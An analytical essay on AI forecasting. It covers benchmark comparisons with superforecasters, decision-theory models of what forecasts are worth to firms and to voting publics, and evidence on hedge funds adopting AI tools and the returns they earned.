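AI did catch up in that order, first on dataset questions and then on market questions. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, although three of them had fallen back below by mid-April as more results came in. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI matched the superforecasters on these questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July. On market questions the superforecasters still had a clear lead in April, but Cassi's system passed them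 in July.

The lag was therefore about two months, which is little support for a theory of political power. The comparison also has flaws. Good Judgment points out that some of the market questions are really dataset questions, such as those asking for the price of a commodity on a given day. Developers also know where the dataset answers come from and can practise on them. Both kinds of question have checkable answers, so the comparison shows what happens when data are scarce, but not what happens when there is no answer to check.

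Metaculus breaks its contest between professionals and bots down by the form of the question:

| Form of question | Professionals' lead, Q2 2025 | Professionals' lead, spring 2026 | Questions, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 14.8 | 2.5 | 63 |
| A number | 23.2 | −3.5 (bots ahead) | 27 |
| Multiple choice | 32.9 | 5.0 | 9 |

The bots gained on every type of question but went ahead only on numerical ones, such as the average price of petrol in April. Metaculus advises against putting much weight on this pattern, since nine multiple-choice questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. Bots have also had an advantage unrelated to foresight on some numerical questions. When the answer has to be a whole number, a program can put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person adjusting a smooth curve can't. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices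 the problem.

Finance should be close to the ideal case for AI, because prices update constantly and results come quickly. Metaculus opened Market Pulse, its finance-only contest with $7,500 in prizes, to bots in summer 2026. Comparing the same bots' results there and on politics would test the premise that AI forecasts best with scoreable targets and fast feedback better than either set of results alone.

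There is much less evidence about longer horizons. ForecastBench's questions run from a week to ten years, but most of those with results so far are short. Metaculus's tournament questions resolve within a few months. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but humans made them. The ideal experiment would be to train a model on data that reveals nothing about the modern world, then have it forecast what came next. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also recommends building models with strict historical cut-offs. Until somebody does this well, AI's record at forecasting the next few months is a poor guide to how well it can forecast the next few decades. Trading desks can ignore this gap, but it matters as much to pension funds as to parliaments.

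### Does the skill carry over?

In an online discussion of another 2026 Forethought article, about how AI could change the way people work out what to believe, one reader gave a pessimistic version of the premise. The reader argued that the inexpensive, knowledgeable machines that now exist have been surprisingly little help outside fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, although a few years ago it was reasonable to hope they would help with almost everything. The reader still couldn't trust an AI to say whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable. The reader thought that companies would probably extend the same training to laboratory science, engineering and short practical tasks, and that philosophy, long-range strategy and even economics would fall behind. The reader included manipulating people among the skills where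 progress was speeding up, because people's reactions provide quick feedback.

Forethought's analysis gives a reason the gap might grow. Where a program can't check an AI's answers, developers can pay people to judge them. But as AI takes over more of the other work of building AI, human judgement becomes the expensive part, so skills that depend on it become more expensive to improve relative to skills that a program can score.

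However, a model may learn something from scoreable questions that it can use on others. Some good forecasting habits, such as looking up how often similar things have happened, also help in deciding whether a policy is sensible. There is some evidence that skills transfer in this way. Specialised forecasting systems are only about six months ahead of general-purpose models like ChatGPT and Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus compared two versions of each of eight models, and the version that did more step-by-step reasoning before answering did better in all eight comparisons. Companies have trained this kind of reasoning largely on mathematics and programming problems, but it seems to help with forecasting elections and petrol prices too.

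The Preseen collaborator at Telling the Future suggests that forecasters often use judgement because the proper analysis would take too long. The collaborator says an AI can do a week's worth of a forecaster's research in half an hour, so it can base almost every step on past records. If much judgement is a substitute for research, it should matter less that nobody can score judgement directly. This argument is more convincing when a town is estimating how many visitors a park would attract than when it is deciding whether it wants them.

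AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about late 2025, and it seemed not to have fully grasped the idea. In November 2026, experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters, though they expected gradual improvement. This weakness matters more to the council than the overall rankings do, because nearly all its questions are about what would happen if it took some action.

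Superforecasters, both human and AI, have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, within the year. AI has since solved one. Some experts think these misses are one error repeated because all AI abilities tend to rise together, the same problem the trading desk has with correlated questions. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly fails in a field that changes this fast. If they are right, forecasters' good record in other fields may be a poor guide to how well they predict the changes a government most needs to prepare for.

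Before anyone can make a forecast, someone has to choose and write the question. Good Judgment reports that when it asked AI to write forecasting questions on complex topics, the questions assumed data that didn't exist, had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer, or missed the political context that would have made them useful, though the company has an interest in finding such failures. Choosing the question is a large part of what a public deliberates about, and a Brier score doesn't measure how well that is done.

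Nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to questions that have no answer, so researchers can only look for similar tasks that do have one. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what that decision caused, which they can't do with a real government's decisions.

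### Picking winners on Kickstarter

Business strategy is one of the fields the pessimistic reader expected to lag. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a small part of it on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help launch new products. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. From 31 October to 2 November 2025, language models and people predicted which projects would raise the most. Csaszar and colleagues published the predictions before anyone knew the results.

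The models and the human participants all worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries. The models compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. 346 managers recruited online divided the same 870 comparisons among themselves. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without AI.

Correlation between the predicted and actual rankings would be 1 for a perfect forecaster and about 0 for a guesser. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74. The three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order, against 67% for the best investor. (The paper's introduction puts the best human at about 60%.)

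These are large gaps, but 30 projects is a small sample, and the difference between Gemini and the best investor just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Picking the best of about twenty models after seeing the results also slightly overstates the models' advantage, although several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored close to 0.7 as well. When the researchers tested the models on 26 other projects, the correlations were somewhat lower and the models ranked in a roughly similar order.

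The managers look much better if the aim is to make money. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top five took nearly 90% of the total, so an investor mainly has to find those few. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five. The best investor's five raised only 50% as much, and random picks would average about 19%. Twelve of the rankings, including the managers', scored above 83%. As a crowd, the managers were poor at ordering mediocre projects, but they spotted the big successes about as well as many of the models did.

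This is decent evidence that skill carries over. The models were general-purpose systems and could not have learned from the outcomes of these campaigns. Their tournament scores also rose with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning, but had no clear link with their scores on tests of general knowledge or programming. That comparison included only 19 models, so the pattern is no more than a hint. Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on most standard tests at the time, came near the bottom of the AI field.

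But the tournament differs considerably from long-range strategy. The campaigns ended within weeks, and Csaszar and colleagues describe the feedback as rapid and public. The models' training data may have included information about thousands of earlier Kickstarter projects. No competitor responded to the predictions, and nobody had to run the businesses afterwards. The money raised is also only a proxy for whether a venture does well, and a weaker one for whether the product is good.

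Csaszar and colleagues suggest building realistic market simulations where models could practise strategic problems that have slow feedback, much as engineers first train robots in simulated worlds. This might shrink the gap between short-range and long-range strategy for firms, because results in a simulated market can be measured in money. Before a model could practise in a simulated town, somebody would have to decide what counts as a good result, and residents often disagree about that.

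## What a better forecast is worth to a firm and to a public

The second premise of the argument is that an actor with one measured goal can turn forecasts into gains more easily than a public whose members want different things. Testing it requires a way to say what a forecast is worth. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by seeing a forecast before choosing. If *a* is an action, *s* is the forecast and *u* is the payoff, the value is

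*V* = E[maxₐ E(*u* | *a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E(*u* | *a*)

E means the average over everything that might happen, and maxₐ means choosing the action with the highest average. So *V* is the expected payoff of the best choice with the forecast, minus that of the best choice without it.

### A firm deciding on a launch

Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a nasal spray. Launching will make $10 million if demand is high and lose $8 million if demand is low, and the company thinks the two are equally likely. Without a forecast, launching is worth 0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $8 million = $1 million on average. Not launching earns nothing, so the company launches.

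A forecast that is right 80% of the time will predict high demand half the time, and launching is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = $6.4 million on average. When it predicts low demand, launching would lose $4.4 million on average, so the company doesn't launch. The company's expected payoff with the forecast is 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 0 = $3.2 million, which makes the forecast worth $2.2 million.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Expected payoff ($ million) | Value of the forecast ($ million) |
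|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Above about 56% accuracy, each extra percentage point is worth $90,000. Below that, the forecast is worth nothing, because a forecast only has value if it could change a decision, and the company would launch even after a prediction of low demand. A more accurate forecast can also be worthless if failure would cost little compared with what success would earn. If a failed launch cost only $1 million, the company would go ahead whatever an 80% accurate forecast predicted.

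The company's best response to the forecast is always at least as good as its old plan, though, because it can still follow that plan whatever the forecast turns out to be. This holds for any rational person who decides alone, as long as the forecast is free and they know how far to trust it.

### A town with three blocs

Suppose a council of 15 is voting on a riverfront tower, which needs eight votes to pass. Supporters want the housing, opponents want open space, and neither group will change its mind. The waverers will vote for the tower if they expect it to pay for itself.

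| Supporters | Waverers | Opponents | Votes for, after a good forecast | Votes for, after a bad forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 6 | The forecast decides |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 8 | Passes either way |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | Fails either way |

The forecast changes a council's decision only if neither supporters nor opponents have a majority without the waverers. Improving its accuracy from 80% to 90% is worth $900,000 to the spray company, but nothing to a council where eight committed supporters already form a majority.

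Even when the waverers decide the vote, the town as a whole may not gain from a forecast. Suppose the waverers, like the company, would gain 10 or lose 8 from the tower, while its supporters would gain 12 and its opponents would lose 6. Without a forecast, the waverers vote yes and the tower goes up, but with a forecast that is right 80% of the time, it goes up only half the time.

| | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Change |
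|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Waverers | 1 | 3.2 | +2.2 |
| Opponents | −6 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | 7 | 6.2 | −0.8 |

The waverers gain exactly what the company did, but the total falls. If the tower were worth only 6 to its supporters, the total would rise by 2.2 instead. The vote comes out the same in both cases because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Company directors can also disagree about a launch, but they can still judge it afterwards by the same profit figure.

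### When disagreement makes a forecast worth more

The supporters in this example would rather the council never asked for a forecast. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) studies this kind of calculation, using the example of a parliament that can try out legal marijuana in part of the country before deciding on the whole. A member who leans against legalisation may vote against the pilot for fear that good results would persuade other members.

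But they also show that voting can make information more valuable. A voter called Jane has to choose between the status quo, which pays 0, and a change that pays her 6 or costs her 1 with equal probability. Deciding alone, she would choose the change and expect 2.5. If she could find out beforehand which it would be, she would expect 3, so the information is worth 0.5 to her. Now let her decide by majority vote with Anne and Bob:

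| Anne's payoff from change (bad news, good news) | Bob's payoff from change (bad news, good news) | What the information is worth to Jane |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 6 | −1, 6 | 0.5 |
| 1, 7 | 2, −4 | 0 |
| −4, 2 | 2, −4 | 3 |

In the middle row, the group chooses the change whatever the news, so Jane gains nothing from hearing it. In the bottom row, Anne and Bob both expect to lose from the change, and without the news they outvote Jane. With the news, Anne always agrees with Jane. The news is then worth six times as much to Jane as it would be if she were deciding alone, because alone she would make a decent choice even without it.

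In general, the information's value to a voter in a group equals its value to that voter alone, plus the expected loss from being outvoted without it, minus the expected loss from being outvoted with it. For Jane in the bottom row, that is 0.5 + 2.5 − 0 = 3. The information is worth a total of 2 to the three voters in this divided group, even though Bob ends up 2 worse off, compared with 1.5 to the group that agrees on everything.

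The premise is too strong if it means that a divided public always gets less from a forecast than a single chooser would. Forecasts help a public most when people disagree because they expect different things to happen, and least when knowing what to expect would deepen their disagreement or when they want things that no forecast could reconcile.

Figueroa and colleagues tested the rule on 159 students at a Colombian university. Each student voted alongside two bots that always voted in their own interest, and decided for the group whether to pay for information. In the first round the bots had the same payoffs as the student, which showed what the information was worth to the student individually. Later rounds changed the bots' payoffs to create disagreement before or after the information arrived. The students followed the rule when the information could change which option they preferred,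 but the results were inconclusive when it couldn't. This shows that people can take other voters into account when those voters are simple and predictable, though councillors often aren't.

Figueroa and colleagues suggest that parliaments may do too little research into new policies because most members start out agreeing that change is too risky. They think independent researchers and civil society may therefore matter more. Cheap AI forecasting should help, since a resident can spend $8 on a question without needing a council vote.

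### Forecasts that leave people worse off

A forecast may also reveal who will gain and who will lose. Suppose a project would let one of a town's three residents gain 9 while the other two lose 1 each. If nobody knows who will gain, each resident expects to gain about 2.3, and all three vote for the project. If they learn from a forecast who will gain, the other two vote it down, and the town loses a project worth 7 overall.

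Van der Straeten and Yamashita (2023), in *On the veil-of-ignorance principle*, find that telling voters everything is often worse for total welfare than telling them only the average effect. In their three-voter example, full disclosure lowers expected welfare by up to a third. Their result assumes a government that wants only to maximise total welfare, but real governments have other reasons to hide who will lose from a policy. Voters may also reject the secrecy. In a 1992 model by Hans Gersbach, which the paper describes, a majority always votes to publish the information, even when this lowers total welfare. A different voting system would not solve the problem, because Gersbach (2000), in *Public information and social choice*, proved that public information can leave any given group of voters worse off under any rule that meets a few basic conditions.

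Keeping voters uninformed has its own danger if some of them might know more than others. *The Perverse Politics of Polarization* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2023) argues that voters who don't know who will gain from a policy become wary of whatever other voters support. A majority can then vote against its own preferences and information, even if its members think it unlikely that anyone else is better informed. If councillors suspect that the tower's supporters have seen private forecasts, that suspicion alone could distort the vote.

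Information can even hurt everyone at once. For example, two farms sit on opposite banks of a river that will flood one of them, but nobody knows which. A dry farm will earn $100,000 and a flooded one nothing, so the farmers agree to share, which guarantees each of them $50,000. If a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer on the dry bank will no longer agree. The prospect of that forecast therefore leaves each farmer with an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, instead of a certain $50,000. Ignoring the forecast wouldn't help a farmer, because the neighbour won't ignore it.

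The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that people in this position would pay an expert to keep quiet. A forecast does no damage if it arrives after the farmers have signed. If an earlier warning lets them save part of the crop, that could outweigh the lost insurance.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general conditions under which taking information away from every player makes all of them better off. By contrast, *Positive value of information in games* identifies a class of games in which the same outcome is best for every player and more information helps them all. For most towns, closing the flood gates in time is probably a case of this kind, but choosing what to build on the riverfront is not.

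### Hirshleifer's corn

In his best-known argument, Hirshleifer asked what a forecast that makes one person rich is worth to the whole community. He distinguished foreknowledge, which means learning early what everybody will find out in time (such as tomorrow's weather), from discovery, which means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden (such as the properties of a new alloy). Most AI forecasts are foreknowledge, because they answer questions that events will settle anyway. But a conditional forecast can be closer to discovery, because events may never settle it.

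In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. A good harvest has a 60% chance. Nobody can store or grow extra corn, but people can trade claims on next year's. A claim to one unit if the harvest is good trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad trades for 0.5. Since everyone is alike, nobody has a reason to trade at these prices.

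Then one trader learns that the harvest will be good. Only this trader knows that claims to bad-year corn are now worthless, and sells all 80 of them for 40 units of today's corn. Those 40 units buy 133 more good-year claims, so the trader ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. If the news had been bad, similar trades would have given the trader 200 units instead of 80. On the logarithmic scale Hirshleifer used to measure well-being, the trader's expected score rises from 9.537 to 10.21, which is equivalent to nearly doubling next year's corn.

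If everybody learns the same news, prices adjust at once, nobody trades, and everyone's expected score stays at 9.537. The news is worth nothing to the community because no one can use it to get more corn, and the trader's gain came from other people.

The result changes when people can produce something. Hirshleifer let each person give up one unit of today's corn for 2.5 more units next year, to be delivered only if the harvest is good or only if it is bad. At the original prices, people choose the bad year because claims to bad-year corn sell for more. A trader who secretly knows that the harvest will be good still chooses the bad year and sells the worthless claims to somebody else. If the news is public, everyone switches to the good year and has 202.5 units instead of 200. A public forecast now does some good, but it brings each person only 2.5 extra units, while the secret forecast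 brings the trader 137.5. Traders therefore have a strong incentive to pay to get the news first. All of that spending is wasted when nobody can produce anything. Here it may not be, because a trader who has already bought claims to good-year corn can profit by making the news public, and 2.5 extra units for every person could add up to more than the traders spent.

The spray company, by contrast, can't sell claims on its own failure to people who haven't seen the forecast. So if it expects low demand, it doesn't build the factory, which saves real resources. Not all of optimisers' gains from forecasting therefore come at someone else's expense. Hirshleifer's argument applies best to trading, where the main use of a forecast is to act before other people know.

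### How much of this happens in real markets

The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought Hirshleifer had made the losers too naive. In *Information and Capital Markets* (Stiglitz, 1981), he pointed out that people who keep losing to better-informed traders could hold on to what they have, or could infer from a rising price that somebody knows something. If two traders did the same research and competed, they would bid the price up until neither made a profit. So the trader gets rich only if the uninformed are irrational and no one else has the same information.

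People do trade with better-informed rivals, however. Stiglitz's explanation was that many of them think they are better informed themselves. His point about rivals is more relevant to AI. A trader with the only good forecasting system can take money from everyone else, but if every trader has one, their advantages mostly cancel out. They still have to pay for the systems, and for being faster than each other.

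Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured such a contest, in which trading firms race to be first to act on new information. Six firms account for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average race is worth about half of the smallest amount by which a price can move, but races are so frequent that the total at stake is around $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. Changing the rules to remove the advantage of speed would cut the market's trading costs by about 17%.

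Kurlat (2019), in *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, estimated that in the underwriting of junk bonds (risky company debt), an extra investment in expertise that earned its owner a dollar was worth 16 cents to society. A firm will pay almost a dollar for that expertise, so the last of this spending costs society more than it returns. The estimate covers only this market and doesn't measure what funds earn from AI.

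### Too much research or too little

Even if traders are rational and all have equally good information, they may do the wrong amount of research. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) models traders who first pay for information and then decide how much to buy at each price. Two side effects, or externalities, act in opposite directions.

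When traders act on what they know, the price comes to reflect it, and other people can learn from the price. The traders aren't paid for this, so they have a reason to do too little research and rely on it too little. But their information also contains errors, which move the price and lead other traders to buy too much or too little. The traders aren't charged for this harm, so they also have a reason to do too much research and rely on it too heavily.

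The harm from errors outweighs the benefit of learning if traders buy less as the price rises, but the benefit is larger if they take a rising price as good news and buy more. Both effects disappear as everyone's information becomes perfect, so very accurate AI forecasting could in principle reduce the problem.

Until then the problem is hard to fix. In this model the best rate for a simple tax on transactions is zero, because the tax doesn't change how much research traders do or how heavily they rely on it. Even a more complex tax, based on prices and on how much each person trades, almost never corrects both trading and research. To correct both, a government would also have to tax or subsidise research directly, or make tax rates depend on the total volume of trade. This is because traders share some of their errors, as they would if they all used the same few AI models. Pavan and colleagues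 judge policies by the sum of everyone's gains and losses, so even an ideal policy could leave some people worse off.

### Prices as a public good

Private forecasting may still help people who never pay for it, because traders who act on what they know change prices that anyone can see. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, describe a manager who announces a takeover, sees the company's share price fall and cancels the deal. The manager may know the company better than any trader, but thousands of traders together may know more about the industry or the other company. Prices can even contain information about things far from finance. A 1984 study found that futures markets could improve on ordinary weather forecasts.

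Some evidence suggests that this benefit has grown. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, found that since 1960, American share prices have become better at predicting company earnings three to five years ahead. Prices have also become better at predicting how much companies invest, and investment has become better at predicting later earnings. These findings are consistent with managers learning from prices, but don't prove that they did.

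But an accurate price doesn't always help with a decision. Bond and colleagues give an example from the economists James Dow and Gary Gorton. Suppose a company will invest only if its share price suggests that a project is good. If traders expect no investment, they have no reason to research the project. The price then correctly reflects that the company won't invest, but the manager can't learn from it whether the company should.

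Private forecasts help the public in this way only if they affect a price before somebody makes a decision, and the price reflects something that person needs to know. A trader who acts a fraction of a second before rivals does very little for a company planning a factory. But a fund that spends months working out that a technology will fail may save other people a lot of money, even if it only wanted to profit when the shares fell.

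Stiglitz also thought markets would produce too much information about which investments are better and too little about which ones suit which people. Suppose a company could make its product in two ways, and some investors strongly prefer one. Those investors would benefit from knowing which one it uses. But if the people who set the share price don't care, an announcement won't move the price, so the company has no reason to make one. The investors who do care could pay for the research together, but they would have trouble finding each other.

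Developers will pay for forecasts of what flats on a town's riverfront would sell for, because those prices affect their profits. Nobody makes money from finding out which residents would use a park there and which would rather have a clinic, so the town will probably have to pay for that research itself.

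## Who has adopted these tools since 2023

The third premise of the argument is that optimising actors adopt AI forecasting tools before anyone else. A property developer has more reason than a town to pay for forecasts, but that doesn't prove that developers buy them first. Many surveys ask organisations whether they "use AI", which can mean at least three things: using it at work, using it for forecasts or strategy, or letting it decide. An analyst who has a chatbot summarise a report is doing the first. A fund that asks an AI how likely a merger is to fail, and takes the answer into account, is doing the second. A fund whose program sells shares before anyone has looked is doing the third. Chatbot use is weak evidence for the premise, because people can use a chatbot to write emails without getting better at predicting anything.

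### Fund managers

Finance has detailed figures on all three. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, surveyed 150 managers about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, for *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* (2025). InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports a survey of 131 fund managers in February and March 2026 by Mercer, a consultancy that assesses them for investors. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), Sheng, Sun and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT use in hedge funds' share trades. Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu counted the hedge funds that describe AI as a source of their trading signals, in a study summarised in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026).

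| What the study counted | Share of firms or funds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI at work | 86% in 2023, 95% in 2025 | AIMA |
| AI in the investment process of at least one strategy | 55% in early 2026 | Mercer |
| Share trades that fit ChatGPT's reading of company calls | 21% in 2022, over 40% in 2023, nearly 60% in 2024 | Sheng and colleagues |
| AI that makes investment recommendations or trades with little or no human input | 5% in early 2026 | Mercer |
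| A strategy built on AI trading signals | 2.7% in 2023 | NBER |

Almost all of the 150 managers in AIMA's sample, who run an estimated $788 billion between them, use a chatbot for something, but very few firms let AI make decisions. The managers also had a reason to report using AI. When AIMA separately asked 18 large investors, such as pension funds, 60% of them (about 11) said they would be more likely to back a hedge fund that spent a meaningful part of its budget on generative AI. Investors may not act on this, though. Chen, Sialm and Xu found no evidence that investors put more money into funds merely because the funds disclosed using AI.

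In the same survey, 58% of managers expected to use generative AI more in their investment process over the next year, up from 20% in 2023, but nobody has checked whether these expectations came true. Mercer's later figure of 55% is closer to a count of actual use, though it includes firms that use AI in only one of their strategies. The most common uses were finding ideas, reading documents and data, and looking for market signals. Few firms used AI to build portfolios or place trades. When Mercer asked what firms had gained, 69% said efficiency and only 8% said better returns. Morningstar's *AI in Active Fund Management* (2026) also found that few managers use generative AI to make investment decisions.

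### Looking for ChatGPT in share trades

Funds rarely say how they make decisions, so Sheng and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in their trades. Large investment companies in the United States have to disclose their shareholdings every quarter. If a fund's purchases follow the assessments ChatGPT would have generated for each company, the fund may be using ChatGPT or a similar tool.

Sheng and colleagues gave ChatGPT transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. They asked it 14 questions about each one, such as how the company expected its revenue or number of employees to change over the next quarter. ChatGPT scored each answer from −1 for a fall to 1 for a rise. This is closer to forecasting than to writing emails, although the scores aren't probabilities and mostly reflect what the company's managers expect.

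Then, for each fund company and each quarter, they tried to explain the changes in its holdings in two ways. One model used five ordinary facts about each share, including the company's size, its profitability and whether analysts had changed their recommendations. The other model used those facts and the 14 scores. The measure of reliance on AI is

reliance = *R*²(ordinary facts and AI scores) − *R*²(ordinary facts alone)

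where *R*² is the share of the variation that a model explains. If the ordinary facts explain 15% of a fund's trades and adding the scores raises this to 41%, the fund's reliance is 0.26. That was the average across 644 hedge fund companies between 2016 and 2024.

An average of 0.26 may overstate the use of AI, because adding any 14 numbers to a model raises its *R*², even if they are random. For a fund with 50 holdings, 14 random numbers would explain about 14/44, or 32%, of the variation that the ordinary facts left unexplained. In the example, where that unexplained share is 0.85, they would add 0.85 × 0.32 ≈ 0.27, slightly more than the average score. With 500 holdings, they would explain only about 3% of the remaining variation. A high score may therefore partly reflect a fund's small number of holdings.

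The adoption figures avoid this problem because they come from a statistical test that allows for the number of variables and holdings. The test counts a fund as an adopter only if random scores would do as well less than 1% of the time. About 3% of funds passed before 2021, when hardly any could have been using such tools, so false alarms seem rare. The share rose to 23% by the end of 2022. Sheng and colleagues subtracted two percentage points for funds that happened to trade the way ChatGPT would.

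Thirty-three of the hedge funds in the sample also answered a survey in 2025, and 21% said they had adopted generative AI for investing by the end of 2022. The figure rose to 33% in 2023 and 63% in 2024, close to the estimates based on their trades. The survey is so small that each fund moves the result by about three percentage points, but two such different methods are unlikely to agree this closely by chance.

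### The funds that earned more

Hedge funds that relied more on AI did better after ChatGPT's underlying model came out in 2022. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with an extra 2–4% a year in abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what a fund's exposure to general market movements would predict. Before 2022, funds with high reliance scores had done no better than others, which makes it less likely that the score simply reflected better managers or funds with few holdings. Sheng and colleagues got similar results when they identified early adopters with the stricter test.

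Sheng and colleagues calculated returns from the shares that each fund disclosed at the end of a quarter, as if the fund had held them unchanged for the next three months. These returns differ from what clients earned because they leave out fees, bets on falling prices, and anything the fund bought and sold in between. Funds also choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have improved in other ways too. Sheng and colleagues used ChatGPT's outages to check this. The link between reliance on AI and higher returns was weaker in quarters with more outages, but only on two of their four measures of returns, and about 80% of the funds they surveyed said outages made little or no difference to their work.

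Other asset managers, such as mutual fund companies, also used AI more but didn't clearly gain from it. One measure showed a slight improvement in their returns and another showed a decline. Even among hedge funds, the gains went to large, old and active firms. Hedge funds that had advertised jobs for AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained 1.32% a quarter from a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on AI, compared with 0.25% for other hedge funds.

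Anyone could use ChatGPT, but the firms with the most expertise gained the most from it, which is evidence against the levelling thesis. A town hall with no data specialists is probably more like the small funds that gained nothing than those firms.

But the study supports the premise less well than it first seems to. Mutual funds are also optimisers with much the same measured goal as hedge funds, so a clear target evidently wasn't enough. Sheng and colleagues suggest that hedge funds had better data and more skilled staff, and that mutual funds face closer scrutiny and narrower rules about what they may buy. A public body could have the same difficulties even if all its members wanted the same thing.

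### What happened to everyone else in the market

Share prices usually respond too little when a company announces its earnings, then drift in the same direction for weeks. Sheng and colleagues found that after 2022, shares owned by hedge funds that relied heavily on AI moved more in the first two days and drifted less over the following three months. Everyone, including people who had never used AI, therefore saw prices that reflected the news sooner.

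Other traders paid for this at first. Dealers who suspect that some customers know more than they do widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay the wider gap too. In 2022 the gap was wider for shares that AI-reliant hedge funds traded heavily, and the effect was seven times as strong on days when companies reported earnings. By 2024 this difference had disappeared and may even have reversed. By then, more than half of hedge funds were using similar tools and had less of an advantage over each other. If adoption in other fields works like this, being first brings an advantage for only a couple of years.

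Chen, Sialm and Xu found a slower version of the same pattern. Before 2017, hedge funds with AI-driven strategies earned about half a percentage point a month more than other hedge funds. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and funds that had adopted AI early lost their lead too. In a comparison within firms, AI funds earned about 0.35 percentage points a month more than the same firm's other funds, so AI itself probably explains some of the earlier success.

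The two studies cover different technologies. The funds in Chen, Sialm and Xu's study mostly trade across whole markets, and many used older kinds of machine learning long before ChatGPT. The funds in Sheng and colleagues' study read company calls and choose individual shares. Language models may have given hedge funds a new advantage just as the old one was fading, and the new one may fade too. Both studies' data end in 2024, well before AI forecasting systems caught up with the best human forecasters, so they can't show what hedge funds earn from 2026 systems.

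AI-driven funds don't seem to have copied each other so far. Their returns had an average correlation of only 0.021 with one another, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy. That could change if more of them start using the same few language models. In Mercer's survey, 24% of managers said that regulation might not cover risks to the whole system, such as many firms making the same trade at once.

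### Buying forecasts from a start-up

Specialist forecasting companies are also selling to finance. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, which sells forecasts to hedge funds, told AFP in October 2026 that these funds are normally the quickest buyers. Saying so could help Preseen sell to funds that haven't bought yet, and his remark is based on the customers a start-up like Preseen sees, which won't include funds that build their own systems. Still, he gave a plausible reason, which is that a fund can move fast when it thinks it can make money from something.

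Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the rival company Mantic, told AFP that its customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions, and that the effect on markets is probably small. He also said that a large American company gets scenarios from Mantic for how regulation of its industry might develop. This is strategic analysis by an optimiser outside finance, but AFP's article doesn't suggest that it is common yet. When Mantic launched in August 2025, UKTN (2025) reported the company's view that human superforecasting had yet to shape the strategy of major companies or governments, partly because they doubted its reliability. Mantic's early investors included the trading firm DRW. On this account, most big companies had been as slow as governments to adopt forecasting, with traders as the exception.

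### Trading profits on prediction markets

Betting exchanges offer the most direct way to make money from an AI forecast. Preseen's other co-founder, Theo Summer, turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, which meant doubling the money nearly 16 times, or about once every two weeks. Only a small starting sum can grow that fast. A fund couldn't have done the same with $35 million, because small markets soon run out of people to bet against.

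Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate these exchanges soon, leaving little for ordinary bettors who can't afford expensive tools. At $8 a question, checking 500 markets costs $4,000, which a trading firm could easily afford but someone with $500 to bet could not. Summer didn't need much capital, but he knew how to build the software.

Letting a general-purpose model trade by itself worked much worse. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), language models trading with real money from 9 February to 9 March 2026 lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. A month is a short test, and newer systems forecast better, but the losses may explain why most fund managers keep a person in charge. A model can forecast decently and still lose money if it bets too much, pays poor prices or trades when the market price is already more accurate than its forecast.

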